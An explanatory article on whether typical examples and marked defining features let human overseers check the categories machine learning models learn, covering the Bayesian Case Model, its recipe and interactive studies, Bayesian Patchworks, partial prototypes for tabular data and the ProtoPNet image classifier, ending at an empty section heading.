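# Can prototypes and feature subspaces let overseers check the categories an AI model has learned?

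## What it means to check a category a model has learned

Machine learning models sort their inputs into groups. People choose some of these groups in advance, such as when they train a classifier on photographs labeled "cat" and "dog". Others arise in training because treating certain inputs alike helps the model fit its data. A group of inputs that a model treats alike is a learned category, whether or not people have a word for it. An overseer, a person who must judge whether a model's categories are acceptable, has no list of them. One proposal is to describe each category by a typical example, the few features that define it and a short name.

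Recipes are a convenient example because most people can judge the result. Kim (2015), in *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, ran a grouping method on a collection of recipes without specifying in advance which kinds of dish exist. The method was the Bayesian Case Model, which Kim, Rudin and Shah (2014) introduced in *The Bayesian Case Model*. For one group, the method picked out a recipe called "Herbs and Tomato in Pasta", whose ingredients are basil, garlic, Italian seasoning, oil, pasta, pepper, salt and tomato.

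To check a category a model has learned, an overseer has to say what is in it and whether it suits its intended use. A loose group of savoury Italian dishes is good enough for a website that suggests dinners, but if the website steers customers away from wheat, the overseer needs to know whether pasta defines the group or just appears in it often.

### Clusters, embeddings and topics

A cluster is a learned category found by grouping data, or a model's internal representations of data, by similarity. Two recipes might count as similar because their ingredient lists overlap. A neural network usually compares embeddings instead, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs internally. *food2vec*, a blog post, describes a recipe tool that averages the embeddings of the foods a user enters and finds the foods with the closest embeddings. For white bread, butter, peanut butter and honey, the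 top recommendation was strawberry. The suggestion is sensible, but an overseer who saw only the numbers could not tell why the tool made it or whether the reason was a good one.

Mixture models, an older family of methods, produce clusters that people can at least print out. A mixture model describes statistically how a data set could have arisen. For a data set of recipes, the simplest version has a fixed number of clusters, each with its own probability for every ingredient. To produce a recipe, the model picks a cluster at random and then draws ingredients according to that cluster's probabilities. To fit the model, a computer searches for clusters, and an assignment of recipes to clusters, that would make the recipes in the data set likely.

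*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) presents a model, LDA, for collections such as text documents. LDA treats each item as a mixture of topics, so one item can belong to several groups at once. If the items are recipes, a topic is a list of ingredients, each with a probability. A chili with chocolate in it might be four-fifths "chili" topic and one-fifth "brownie" topic. For each ingredient, the model picks one of these topics with those probabilities, then draws an ingredient from that topic's list.

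An overseer using LDA usually sees the top of each topic's ingredient list. The list shows how common each ingredient is across the topic, which no single recipe can show, but not which ingredients go together. Suppose that every recipe has ten ingredients and that a topic's list puts oil at 5% and butter at 5%. Half the recipes could use both fats and the rest neither, or every recipe could use exactly one. Kim makes the same complaint using faces, noting that a model that draws each feature independently can easily generate eyes and a nose that could not occur on one person. She adds that even users with technical training may struggle to read such distributions when a cluster spreads over many features.

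### What an example adds, and what it leaves open

A prototype is a whole example, part of an example or a learned vector that stands for a category. The recipe "Herbs and Tomato in Pasta" is a whole-example prototype. Because somebody wrote the recipe, we know its eight ingredients can occur together, and a cook can picture the dish at once.

The prototype does not show which of the eight ingredients help to define the group. Each one either does or does not, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Excluding the combination in which no ingredient defines the group leaves 255 possible sets of defining ingredients, all compatible with the same prototype.

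The choice among them changes what the group contains. For example, a deliberately strict rule would include a recipe only if it has every defining ingredient. We can apply this rule to three invented recipes: macaroni cheese (pasta, butter, milk, cheese, salt), tomato soup (tomato, basil, onion, oil, salt) and a bolognese (pasta, tomato, meat, onion, garlic, oil).

| Defining ingredients | Macaroni cheese | Tomato soup | Bolognese |
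|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | in | out | in |
| tomato and basil | out | in | out |
| pasta and tomato | out | out | in |
| garlic and oil | out | out | in |

The last two rows have the same entries for all three recipes, so an overseer who checked only these dishes could not tell a group of tomato pastas from a group that includes anything fried in garlic.

A feature subspace is the subset of input features marked as defining a category, so marking it picks one set out of the 255. Kim gives an example from another recipe group. The group's prototype, "Generic chili recipe", has ten ingredients, which allow 1,023 non-empty sets, and the marked subspace is beer, chili powder and tomato. The recipe also contains garlic, meat and onion, but they are not marked as defining.

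An overseer who can run the model could also find the defining set by deleting one ingredient at a time from the pasta recipe and checking whether the recipe drops out of the group. Under the strict rule, eight deletions recover the set exactly. This rarely works as cleanly on real models. If either basil or Italian seasoning is enough to keep a recipe in, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. There can also be more than 255 possibilities, because the absence of something can define a category too. When Kim applied the method to handwritten digits, the marked pixels included blank areas. A 7 differs from a 9 partly in having no ink on the left, where the loop of the 9 would be.

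For ingredients, naming the feature is nearly enough, since an ingredient is either in the recipe or not. Numerical features need values as well. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper on explaining models of tabular data, give the example of a "luxury property" category, defined as an area of at least 250 square metres, at most 2 kilometres from the centre, and built in 2020 or later. The feature names alone (area, distance and year) would fit a category of cheap old cottages just as well. This example is a prototype made from part of a record. Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer such partial prototypes to whole records because a person sees a photograph as one thing but has to read a table row column by column, and a row can have 500 columns.

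The label is the short name or description that a person or another model gives to a category. Overseers can use it to search for the category, discuss it and compare it with a rule. But a label can overstate what the members of a category have in common. In Kim's digit experiment, one cluster held both 3s and 5s, which tend to have ink in the same places. People have no ordinary word for that group, and anyone who saw only a 5 as its prototype would probably have called it "fives".

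A feature subspace is different from a linear subspace, which is a set of directions in a network's internal representation rather than a set of ingredients or columns. Suppose a network's embeddings of recipes shift in a consistent direction as the dishes get sweeter. Multiplying each number in a recipe's embedding by the matching number in that direction, and adding up the products, gives the recipe a score for sweetness. But the direction doesn't come labeled "sweet". Somebody has to find it, for instance with a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite another model's embeddings as a sum of a few learned directions), and then label it. The ingredients in a feature subspace already have names, so people can read it without the labeling step.

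### Four things an overseer may need to do

The word "check" covers several tasks, and a description that serves one of them may fail at another.

The easiest skill to test is recognition, which means deciding whether a new item belongs to the category described. Predicting the model's output is harder, because the model may classify items differently from a person. For example, a lasagne's ingredient list may include "lasagne sheets" but never the word "pasta". A cook would still recognise it as a pasta dish, but a model that compares ingredient words may leave it out. An overseer who relies on the cook's understanding of the category would then predict the model's output wrongly.

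Experiments do not always separate understanding the model from knowing the subject. Kim asked participants to assign recipes to groups and scored them against answers that two people had coded by hand. Those answers matched the model's own assignments for every recipe in the test, so a participant who knew food well would have earned the same marks as one who understood the model's behaviour.

An overseer needs knowledge from outside the model to notice that a category is wrong. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a tutorial, describes a case from the 1990s in which a model built to predict patients' risk of death learned that people with asthma were at lower risk from pneumonia. Doctors considered these patients high-risk and treated them aggressively, which is a likely reason they looked safe in the records. Asthma was a spurious feature, one that occurs with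 a category in the training data but does not belong to it. An overseer who didn't know how hospitals treat asthma could have learned the rule and predicted the model's output for every asthmatic patient without noticing anything wrong.

A category can also be wrong even if it contains no spurious feature. Kim describes a retailer that wants to pair sales staff with customers. Grouping customers by what they buy may fit the data as well as grouping them by region. But if the sales teams are already organised by region, only the regional grouping is easy to use, and measures of fit would not show this.

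Some evidence suggests that clear explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's faults. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's feature weights, clearly laid out, were worse at detecting a faulty model than people who saw only a black box. This result concerns feature weights, so it is not direct evidence against prototypes, but it shows that people who can read an explanation won't necessarily catch the errors in it.

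The tasks do not strictly build on one another either. The same paper describes a hypothetical model of financial risk that links applicant numbers between 1000 and 5000 to applications made after noon. Someone who saw those two features marked together would have reason enough to distrust the category, even if they could not predict any of the model's outputs.

To correct a category, an overseer needs a way to change the model that has the intended effect. In an interactive version of her method, Kim let users replace a group's prototype or change which features were marked as defining. She warns that a user who insists that running time should define a group of films may get an unexpected grouping, because the films may not divide well by length. Deleting a spurious feature may not be enough. If the asthma column is removed, a column recording inhaler prescriptions could bring the same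 pattern back, and the overseer would have to notice it again.

### Where the description comes from

Prototypes, feature subspaces and labels can all be either built into a model or produced post hoc. A built-in explanation consists of components the model is trained to use when making predictions. For example, a model with built-in prototypes computes its output by comparing the input with them. A post hoc explanation is produced after the model has been trained, so a model explained with post hoc prototypes may not have used any prototypes to compute its output.

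The difference matters for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what determines the model's output. Suppose a model groups recipes almost entirely by whether "Italian seasoning" is among the ingredients. A post hoc method might present "Herbs and Tomato in Pasta" as the typical member, and a second model might add the label "pasta dishes". The recipe is in the group and the label fits it, but an overseer would wrongly expect the group to include macaroni cheese and exclude roast chicken with Italian seasoning. Karolczak and Stefanowski raise a related worry that when language models narrate predictions from tabular data, the text can sound plausible but have no basis in the logic of the model it is meant to explain.

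A description can be faithful to the model even if the category it describes is a bad one. A faithful description of the asthma rule would have shown a doctor the fault, while an unfaithful one, with a typical low-risk patient who happened to be young and otherwise healthy, could have made the same model look sound. Building prototypes into the model removes one source of error, because the model then computes with them, but the overseer still has to work out which aspects of an example affect the comparison.

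Researchers disagree about whether and how to use prototypes for oversight. Some would build prototypes into models, so that overseers inspect the same examples the model uses to make predictions. Others would extract prototypes from trained models, because this leaves the model unchanged and works on systems that weren't designed to be explained. Sceptics would not rely on prototypes for oversight at all, because an example can seem to a person to fit a category while the model responds to something else in it.

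## The case for pairing each cluster with a typical example and its defining features

Kim and colleagues motivate the Bayesian Case Model with studies of the fire service, where skilled decision makers match a new situation to a typical one in which they know what usually works. If people think this way, a description of a cluster should include a typical case they can match new items against.

An example on its own gives people too many features to match, so the description of a cluster also has to pick out the ones that matter for the comparison. For instance, someone who shares your taste in horror films is a useful guide to horror films even if you disagree about cartoons. Kim and colleagues therefore describe each cluster by a real item from the data and a set of features marked as important.

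Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, solves problems by looking up similar solved examples. But people have to supply the solutions, and the method does not find groups in the data by itself. Mixture models find groups but describe them as lists of probabilities. The Bayesian Case Model is a mixture model in which every cluster also has a prototype and a feature subspace.

The psychological evidence supports this design only indirectly. An experienced fire officer has seen many fires and knows what made them alike, whereas an overseer may be seeing a prototype for the first time. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which people were more confident in a system's solutions when shown example cases than when shown the solution alone or the solution with the rule behind it. For oversight, confidence should rise or fall with the soundness of the category, and a general rise in confidence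 doesn't show that it does.

### How the model generates data

Suppose there are N items with P features each, and the user has chosen a number of clusters, S. The Bayesian Case Model generates the data in these steps:

1. For each cluster s, pick one of the N items at random. This is the prototype, pₛ.
2. For each feature j of the cluster, toss a weighted coin. With probability q the indicator ωₛⱼ equals 1, which marks the feature as relevant to the cluster. Otherwise it equals 0. The relevant features make up the feature subspace.
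3. Give each possible value v of the feature a score, g(v). The score is λ(1 + c) if the feature is relevant and v is the prototype's value. In every other case it is λ.
4. Use the scores to draw a list of probabilities, φₛⱼ, from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. On average, each value's probability equals its share of the total score.
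5. For each item i, draw mixture weights πᵢ from another Dirichlet distribution, with a setting called α. The weights are the item's expected shares in the clusters.
6. For each feature of the item, pick a cluster zᵢⱼ according to those weights, then draw the feature's value xᵢⱼ from that cluster's probabilities.

Suppose a cluster's prototype is red, and the possible colours are red, yellow and blue. Kim and colleagues used λ = 1 and c = 50 in their experiment on handwritten digits. If colour is relevant, these settings give red a score of 51 and yellow and blue scores of 1 each, so the average probability of red is 51/53, or about 0.96. If colour is irrelevant, all three scores are 1 and the average probability of red is one third. Members of the cluster therefore usually match the prototype on relevant features and vary freely on the rest.

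Step 6 picks a cluster separately for each feature, so an item's features can come from several clusters, as in LDA. A small α makes this rare. In the digit experiment, α was 0.01, so almost all of an item's features came from a single cluster.

### Fitting the model to real data

Real data come without prototypes or indicators, so a computer has to infer them from the data. Kim and colleagues use collapsed Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with random assignments and revises one unknown at a time, drawing each new value from its probability distribution given the data and the current guesses for everything else. "Collapsed" means that some algebra removes the probabilities φ and π, leaving only counts, such as how many members of a cluster are red.

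To decide whether colour is relevant to a cluster, the sampler compares how probable the members' colours are if colour is relevant and if it is irrelevant. Suppose the cluster has ten members, nine of them red like the prototype and one blue. If colour is relevant, the first red has a probability of 51/53. Each colour observed adds one to that colour's score, so the second red has a probability of 52/54, and so on up to 59/61 for the ninth. The blue member has a probability of 1/62. The product of these probabilities is about 0.0117. If colour is irrelevant, the first red has a probability of 1/3, and the same procedure gives a product of about 0.0015.

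The sampler then multiplies the two results by the prior chances, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.00935 and 0.00030. The probability of switching the feature on is 0.00935 divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.97. Other splits give the following results:

| Members with the prototype's colour | Members with one other colour | Probability that colour is switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.995 |
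| 9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.008 |

The paper writes this comparison with the Beta function B, which does the multiplying. Here n stands for the counts of each colour, g₁ for the scores with the feature switched on and g₀ for the scores with it switched off:

relevant: q × B(g₁ + n) / B(g₁)

irrelevant: (1 − q) × B(g₀ + n) / B(g₀)

The printed formula leaves out the brackets around 1 − q. Without them, the feature with the 9–1 split gets a probability of less than 0.01 instead of 0.97, and even a feature with the same value in every member of a cluster would be off more often than on. Kim and colleagues' published clusters do have marked features, so the error is probably in the typesetting and not in the program that produced the results.

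The printed formula for assigning features to clusters has two more errors. The first is that its denominator adds up scores across clusters when it should add them up across colours. Suppose clusters A and B each have ten colour entries so far. In A, colour is relevant, the prototype is red and nine entries are red. In B, colour is irrelevant and three entries are red. With the correct denominator, a new red entry has a probability of 60/63 under A and 4/13 under B. If the item's other features favour neither cluster, the entry joins A with a probability of 0.76. With the printed denominator, that probability rises to 0.94, because the formula penalises B for treating colour as irrelevant. The second error is that the formula doesn't remove an entry from the counts before reassigning it, so each entry counts as evidence for keeping its current assignment.

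In its explanation of step 3, the paper also gives the larger score as λ + c, although its formula gives λ(1 + c). The two are equal when λ is 1. *Latent Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, used λ = 2, which makes λ + c equal to 52 and λ(1 + c) equal to 102.

Kim and colleagues also sample the prototypes. Their paper gives no formula for that step, but one follows from the model. An item's chance of becoming the prototype depends on how well its values on the relevant features predict those of the other members. Its values on irrelevant features have no effect, because the scores for those features are the same whatever the prototype is. If several items are equally good, Kim and colleagues pick one arbitrarily.

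An overseer should treat a prototype as typical only in its marked features. The earlier version of the paper gives a cluster of punches, with "Spiced-punch" as its prototype and lemon juice, orange juice and pineapple juice as the marked ingredients. The recipe also contains whole cloves, but a punch without cloves that matched it on every relevant feature could equally well have been the model's prototype.

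### What a marked feature means

The indicator ωₛ records agreement within a cluster. The sampler marks a feature based only on counts of its values among the cluster's own members, so it can mark features that don't distinguish one cluster from another. Suppose the data record whether each recipe contains each ingredient. If none of ten pasta recipes contains anchovies, the sampler marks the absence of anchovies with a probability of 0.97. It does the same for ten brownie recipes without anchovies, even though this feature doesn't help anyone tell pasta from brownies.

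The digit experiment shows a version of this. Most digits are blank near the edges of the image, so the marked areas included the borders in the early rounds of sampling. Kim and colleagues report that the pixels marked in later rounds define the digit better. Differences between clusters affect the result indirectly, because the sampler compares clusters when it assigns items to them, which is a separate step from the marking.

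The number of marked features also depends on q, which the user sets. In the 8–2 case from the table, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts the probability of a mark from 0.82 to 0.12. Kim and colleagues varied q over this range and found that accuracy changed little. But an overseer reading the marks would want to know whether the same features stay marked, which accuracy does not measure.

If somebody adds a classifier, the marks describe even less of what determines the output. To classify items, Kim and colleagues pass the mixture weights πᵢ to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns its own weights for the clusters. The combination was about as accurate as LDA, or better, but the support vector machine never receives the indicators. One trained to predict which recipes need an oven would probably learn to treat membership of the punch cluster as strong evidence against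 an oven. From the marks on the three juices, an overseer could learn what the punches have in common, but not how the classifier uses the cluster.

Prototypes and indicators help determine which items go in each cluster, so the description is part of the clustering. It does not by itself explain any system that later uses the clusters.

### The recipe experiment

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could use the descriptions to sort recipes. Each of 24 participants saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, but not their names or instructions, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For eight of the recipes, each cluster's description was the ingredient list of its prototype. For the other eight, it was the top ingredients of an LDA topic, cut to the same length as the prototype's list. Half the participants started with the prototypes and half with the topics.

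Kim reproduces one of the screens. The new dish includes peach, egg, cream cheese, sour cream and whipped cream. One of the four categories has an example with crackers, cream cheese, sour cream and pie filling, while the others include ingredients such as chili powder, cranberry and hot sauce. Anyone who has made a cheesecake will easily match the new dish to the category with crackers and pie filling.

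Participants chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA's ingredient lists, a gain of just over one correct answer per person out of eight. They averaged about 32 seconds per question with both, and their questionnaire answers showed no significant preference for either. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants did not realise they had done better with prototypes. A developer who chose a format by asking people which they liked would have missed the difference in accuracy.

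The comparison was fair to LDA in some respects. Kim and colleagues reran LDA from different starting points until the correct clusters were recognisable in its output, so participants did not have to make sense of a failed run. However, the statistics are weaker than they look, because the reported test result matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent, even though each participant gave 16 of them. Comparing each participant's two scores would have suited the design better. A difference of this size may well hold up in that analysis, but the published figures are not enough to check.

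A more important limit is that participants saw prototypes without feature subspaces, according to both versions of the paper. The experiment therefore supports showing people a whole example instead of a list of common ingredients, but it provides no evidence for the other half of the proposal, marking the defining ingredients. Marking them might have raised the score further by directing attention to the right ingredients, or lowered it, for instance if participants had rejected a chili because it contained no beer.

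The task also tested only recognition. All the clusters were sensible and matched familiar dishes, so nobody had to notice a wrong category.

### Letting people correct the clusters

*iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) describes the interactive version of the model, in which users can change prototypes and marked features. Users indicate whether they are "somewhat confident" or "very confident" in each change.

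The first answer adjusts the prior by replacing the feature's q with Hq, capped at 1, where H is a constant greater than 1. The report does not give H, but a value of 1.2 would raise q from 0.8 to 0.96. In the colour example, this would raise the chance that the feature is on from 0.39 to 0.80 with a 7–3 split, but only from 0.008 to 0.05 with a 5–5 split. The user's opinion therefore decides the outcome only when the data leave it in doubt. This works only if H is below 1.25, because at 1.25 or above q reaches 1 and the feature is always on, however little the members agree. The printed rule also cannot lower q, although the interface lets users mark a feature as unimportant.

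If the user is very confident, the program sets the indicator to the user's choice, and the sampler revises only the cluster assignments. To give the sampler a better starting point, the program moves every entry that matches the prototype on that feature into the cluster and assigns the others at random. The final grouping may still differ from what the user wanted if the data do not divide that way. In that case, the program displays an explanation, for example that a different feature seems to be more important in this group.

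These messages could be useful for oversight because they show where a person's idea of a category differs from the data. But after a very confident correction, the mark records what the user asked for, and someone else who looks at the cluster later could mistake it for a pattern in the data.

Kim and colleagues tested the interactive version with 24 participants and data sets of simple shapes. Each shape had two or three features, such as colour and pattern, and several groupings fitted the data equally well by design. Participants first said how they would like to group the shapes. They then saw the ordinary model's grouping, rated on a five-point scale how well it matched their preference, made changes and rated the final grouping. They did this for eight data sets, and the ratings rose significantly in all of them.

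The report's statistics cannot be right as described. It gives z values of about 6.1 for a test on paired ratings, but 24 pairs can produce a z value of at most about 4.9, even if every rating goes up. A different test or a calculation error could explain the discrepancy. The report also gives no average ratings, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

The rise in ratings is unsurprising, because participants had named the features they cared about and could then mark them, and the data supported their choice as well as any other. An overseer faced with a bad category will probably have a harder time, since the model will often have formed that category because it fits the data well. The study did not include that situation.

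In a small pilot closer to real use, three teachers of introductory Python courses used the system to group students' solutions to programming exercises before writing comments and a marking scheme. They said that it let them give feedback on a larger share of the submissions than two static displays did, and one said that seeing a keyword in the context of a whole program helped her choose which keywords to mark. But a single submission that did not belong in its group was enough to confuse them. They also wanted to mark higher-level features, such as the structure of the code, but the system offered only keywords, and people can correct a category only in terms of the features the model has.

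### Comparing each case with its own neighbours

A cluster has one prototype and one set of marked features, which represent every member. *Bayesian Patchworks* (Moghaddass and Rudin, 2018) removes this restriction with a model that can match each new patient to several past patients. Someone with a heart condition and a sports injury can resemble one past patient in the heart condition and another in the injury, and the model marks a separate set of relevant features for each match.

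The past patients, or neighbours, determine the probabilities of the new patient's feature values. Each possible value of a feature starts with a score of 0.001 and gains 2 points for every neighbour who has both that value and a mark on that feature. If three neighbours have a mark on chest pain, two with type 4 and one with type 3, the scores are about 4 and 2, so type 4 has an average probability of two thirds. In the Bayesian Case Model, the corresponding probability would come from a single prototype.

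The method also uses the neighbours' diagnoses to predict the patient's. If 30 of a patient's 40 neighbours had heart disease, the predicted probability is about 75%. The neighbours are therefore a built-in explanation of the prediction, unlike the Bayesian Case Model's prototypes when a separate classifier makes the prediction. The marked features have less influence. In the basic version, they help determine which patients count as neighbours, but not how much each neighbour's diagnosis counts. A second version gives more weight to neighbours who share more marked features with the patient.

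Moghaddass and Rudin applied the model to public data on heart disease and breast cancer recurrence. They checked the marks by ranking the features by importance and retraining the model on only a few at a time. The model did about as well with the top three features as with the full set, and worse with lower-ranked ones. This is some evidence that the marks reflect which features are useful for prediction, at least on average across patients, but it does not show that the marks for any particular patient are right.

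The paper also shows what a doctor would see: sample patients next to their four most influential neighbours. With the settings Moghaddass and Rudin used, a patient has 40 neighbours on average, so most of the votes come from people who are not shown. A doctor might find all four neighbours convincing and still have little idea why the model made its prediction.

The larger drawback for overseers is that each patient has a personal set of neighbours, so there is no list of clusters to review and approve. Moghaddass and Rudin acknowledge that their model may not suit policy decisions about subpopulations. Overseers can use it to examine one prediction at a time, but to learn, for example, how it treats patients with asthma, they would have to collect the neighbours of many patients and look for patterns.

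### The argument for partial prototypes in tables

The most recent statement of the psychological case comes from Karolczak and Stefanowski, who apply it to partial prototypes such as the "luxury property" category. They do not propose an algorithm or report a new experiment. Their argument draws on research about how people think:

- **Categories:** People classify things by comparing them with a typical member, while many classifiers work by drawing boundaries. An explanation in terms of boundaries forces users to work out the typical member for themselves.
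- **Effort:** Recognising a familiar pattern is quick, whereas weighing up a list of feature scores is slow. Users could screen predictions quickly with prototypes and save careful analysis for the ones that look odd.
- **Memory:** People can hold only about seven items in mind. Several features that belong together may take up only one of those places.
- **Warning signs:** When a model's prototype clashes with the user's own idea of the category, the surprise should make the user stop and think.

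Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly in other settings. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a user study in which people preferred examples to feature scores and understood them better, but the study used images, text and audio. They also cite a study of prototypical parts in image classifiers. For the last point, they rely on experiments in which interventions designed to force users to think made people rely less on an AI's advice. Karolczak and Stefanowski extend that finding to prototypes themselves. None of this evidence shows that people understand partial prototypes in tables, and they describe the claimed cognitive benefits as "largely unproven" in applied, high-stress settings.

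The argument about warning signs also has a gap, because a clash can alert users only if the prototype looks wrong. In the pneumonia case, a young and otherwise healthy prototype would have passed the quick check, and users would never have started the careful analysis that was supposed to follow.

Karolczak and Stefanowski define a concept as a group of features that the model uses as a single unit, whether or not people can immediately interpret it. This definition is sensible for auditing, since a model may well combine features in ways that make no sense to anyone. But the benefits for speed and memory depend on people recognising the combination. They would have to remember an applicant number and a time of day as two separate things, even if the model used them as one concept.

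Karolczak and Stefanowski write that tabular models still lack a general way to find such concepts automatically. They criticise one existing method because it identifies the features that matter but not their values. The Bayesian Case Model, which they do not cite, avoids that problem because its indicator selects the features and its prototype supplies the values. Kim and colleagues also describe a variant for numerical features, which counts a value as matching if it is close enough to the prototype's. A house of 300 square metres could then stand for houses between 250 and 350, but the variant could not express "at least 250". The model also finds clusters in data, whereas Karolczak and Stefanowski want neural networks that make predictions from the concepts they find.

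Karolczak and Stefanowski raise a problem that applies directly to Kim and colleagues' approach. If a prototype is a real record, showing it to overseers may reveal a real patient's or borrower's data. They suggest generating artificial prototypes with mathematical guarantees of privacy. That would protect the people in the data, but overseers could no longer be certain, as they can with a real case, that the prototype's features can occur together. An artificial patient might have a combination of test results that no real patient could have, and the overseer would need some other way to find that out.

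## The case for building prototypes into neural networks

Kim and colleagues used a separate support vector machine to classify handwritten digits. Cynthia Rudin, who helped design the Bayesian Case Model, wants the explanation and the prediction to come from the same calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision matters, people should use a model they can follow instead of training a second model to explain one they can't.

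She argues that if the second model reproduced everything the first model computes, nobody would need the first, and that otherwise the second model is wrong in some cases. For example, an explanation that agrees with the first model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely and still be false. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In the American data Rudin has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions using race. A judge who read that explanation would believe the first model predicts a higher risk for people because they are black, although race is not one of its inputs.

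A post hoc explanation can be incomplete and still be true. For example, "Deleting the postcode does not change this prediction" can be true of a black box even though it leaves most of the calculation undescribed. Rudin treats incomplete explanations as false when she writes that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". Her stronger argument is the practical one that people who rely on a post hoc explanation have to troubleshoot two models, the original and the one that explains it. If the explanation is part of the computation, nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

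Small models meet this standard easily. One of Rudin's examples predicts rearrest with three rules about age, sex and past offences, which anyone can apply by hand. A neural network that classifies photographs has far too many weights for that. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, therefore divide the network's work into two steps. First, the network turns a picture into features. People may be unable to follow how it does this, but they can look at the picture and judge whether the network has found a particular feature. The network then combines the features in a calculation simple enough to follow. This is a weaker standard than the three rules meet, because only the second step has to be understandable.

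Rudin and colleagues also recommend comparing parts of examples instead of whole examples. A cheesecake with strawberry topping may follow a plain cheesecake recipe for the cake and a strawberry pancake recipe for the sauce. A single whole-recipe prototype would match only part of the dish.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier on this plan and called it ProtoPNet. It was the first part-prototype network, meaning an image classifier that scores classes by comparing image regions with learned prototypes. The main version identifies 200 species of bird in these steps:

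1. A convolutional network, a standard type of network for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. Each patch has an embedding, z.
2. The network measures the squared distance ‖z − p‖² between each of the 49 embeddings and each prototype p. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length as an embedding. Each species has ten of them, which makes 2,000 in total.
3. The network converts distances into similarity scores and keeps each prototype's best match in the photograph.
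4. For each species, the network multiplies the 2,000 scores by learned weights and adds up the results. A standard function called softmax then turns the species' totals into probabilities.

The formula for the score in step 3 is:

g(p) = max over patches z of log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch matches the prototype exactly and otherwise has little effect. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

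Chen and colleagues show how the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. One of that species' prototypes, taken from a woodpecker's head, matches the head in the photograph with a score of 6.499. Another, taken from a wing, matches the wing with a score of 4.392. If both scores had a weight of 1, they would add 10.891 to the species' total. The other prototypes add their own amounts, and the red-bellied woodpecker has the highest total.

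The scores understate how much the matches differ. If we ignore ε and solve the formula for the squared distance, we get about 0.0015 for the head and 0.0125 for the wing. The wing's squared distance from its prototype is therefore about eight times the head's, although its score is only a third lower.

The learned categories are the groups of patches that lie close to each prototype, such as red woodpecker heads. People chose the 200 species in advance, so an overseer doesn't need to discover those. To check a learned category, an overseer can look at the patches nearest to its prototype and judge whether they belong together and whether they are good evidence for the prototype's species.

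Once the network has computed the embeddings, anyone could redo the rest with a calculator. Chen and colleagues write that the explanations are "not created posthoc" because the scores they show are the ones the network added up. They contrast this with attention maps, which highlight the regions a network attended to but don't show what it compared them with.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

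Training starts with the embeddings and prototypes, while the weights in the final sum stay fixed. A prototype's weight is 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. The training procedure minimises three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

Clst = average over photographs of the smallest ‖z − p‖² for prototypes of the right species

Sep = −(average over photographs of the smallest ‖z − p‖² for prototypes of other species)

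Cross-entropy penalises the network for giving the right species a low probability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other two terms. Suppose the smallest squared distance from any patch of a cardinal photograph to a cardinal prototype is 0.2, and the smallest to any other species' prototype is 0.5. The photograph contributes 0.2 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep. Training lowers the loss by reducing the first distance and increasing the second.

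Sep makes the prototypes distinctive, whereas the features marked by the Bayesian Case Model don't have to be. For example, Sep penalizes a prototype that shows a patch of plain brown feathers, because such patches occur on many species.

At this point each prototype is a list of numbers that need not match anything in a photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each one with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of its species. After this projection, people can look at the photograph each prototype came from. An earlier design used a second network to draw pictures of its prototypes, but the pictures did not look realistic when the training data were natural photographs.

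Projection can change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes don't move far, subject to some technical conditions, and if the winning species leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ, where

Δ = m log[ (1 + δ)(2 − δ) ]

Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that helps set how far the prototypes may move. The product in the brackets is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per species the lead must exceed 20 log 2, or about 13.9. Softmax turns a lead of that size into odds of about a million to one, so the theorem covers only predictions the network is almost certain about. The bound describes the worst case, so many other predictions probably also stay the same when the prototypes move, but this would need to be tested.

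Finally, training adjusts the weights in the sum, pushing those linking each prototype to other species towards zero. This discourages the network from choosing a species mainly because the bird doesn't look like the others, so an overseer can concentrate on the ten prototypes of the predicted species.

A separate procedure produces the rectangles that people see on the photographs. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The network computes with the embedding and never uses the rectangle, so the rectangle is a post hoc explanation and needs the same checking as any other.

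A rectangle also gives an overseer less information than a feature subspace would. It shows which parts of the images the network matched, but Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out in *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype networks, that the match does not show whether the network compared colour, shape or texture. An overseer who sees two red heads may assume that the colour mattered when the network responded to the outline of the beak.

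### Later designs for images

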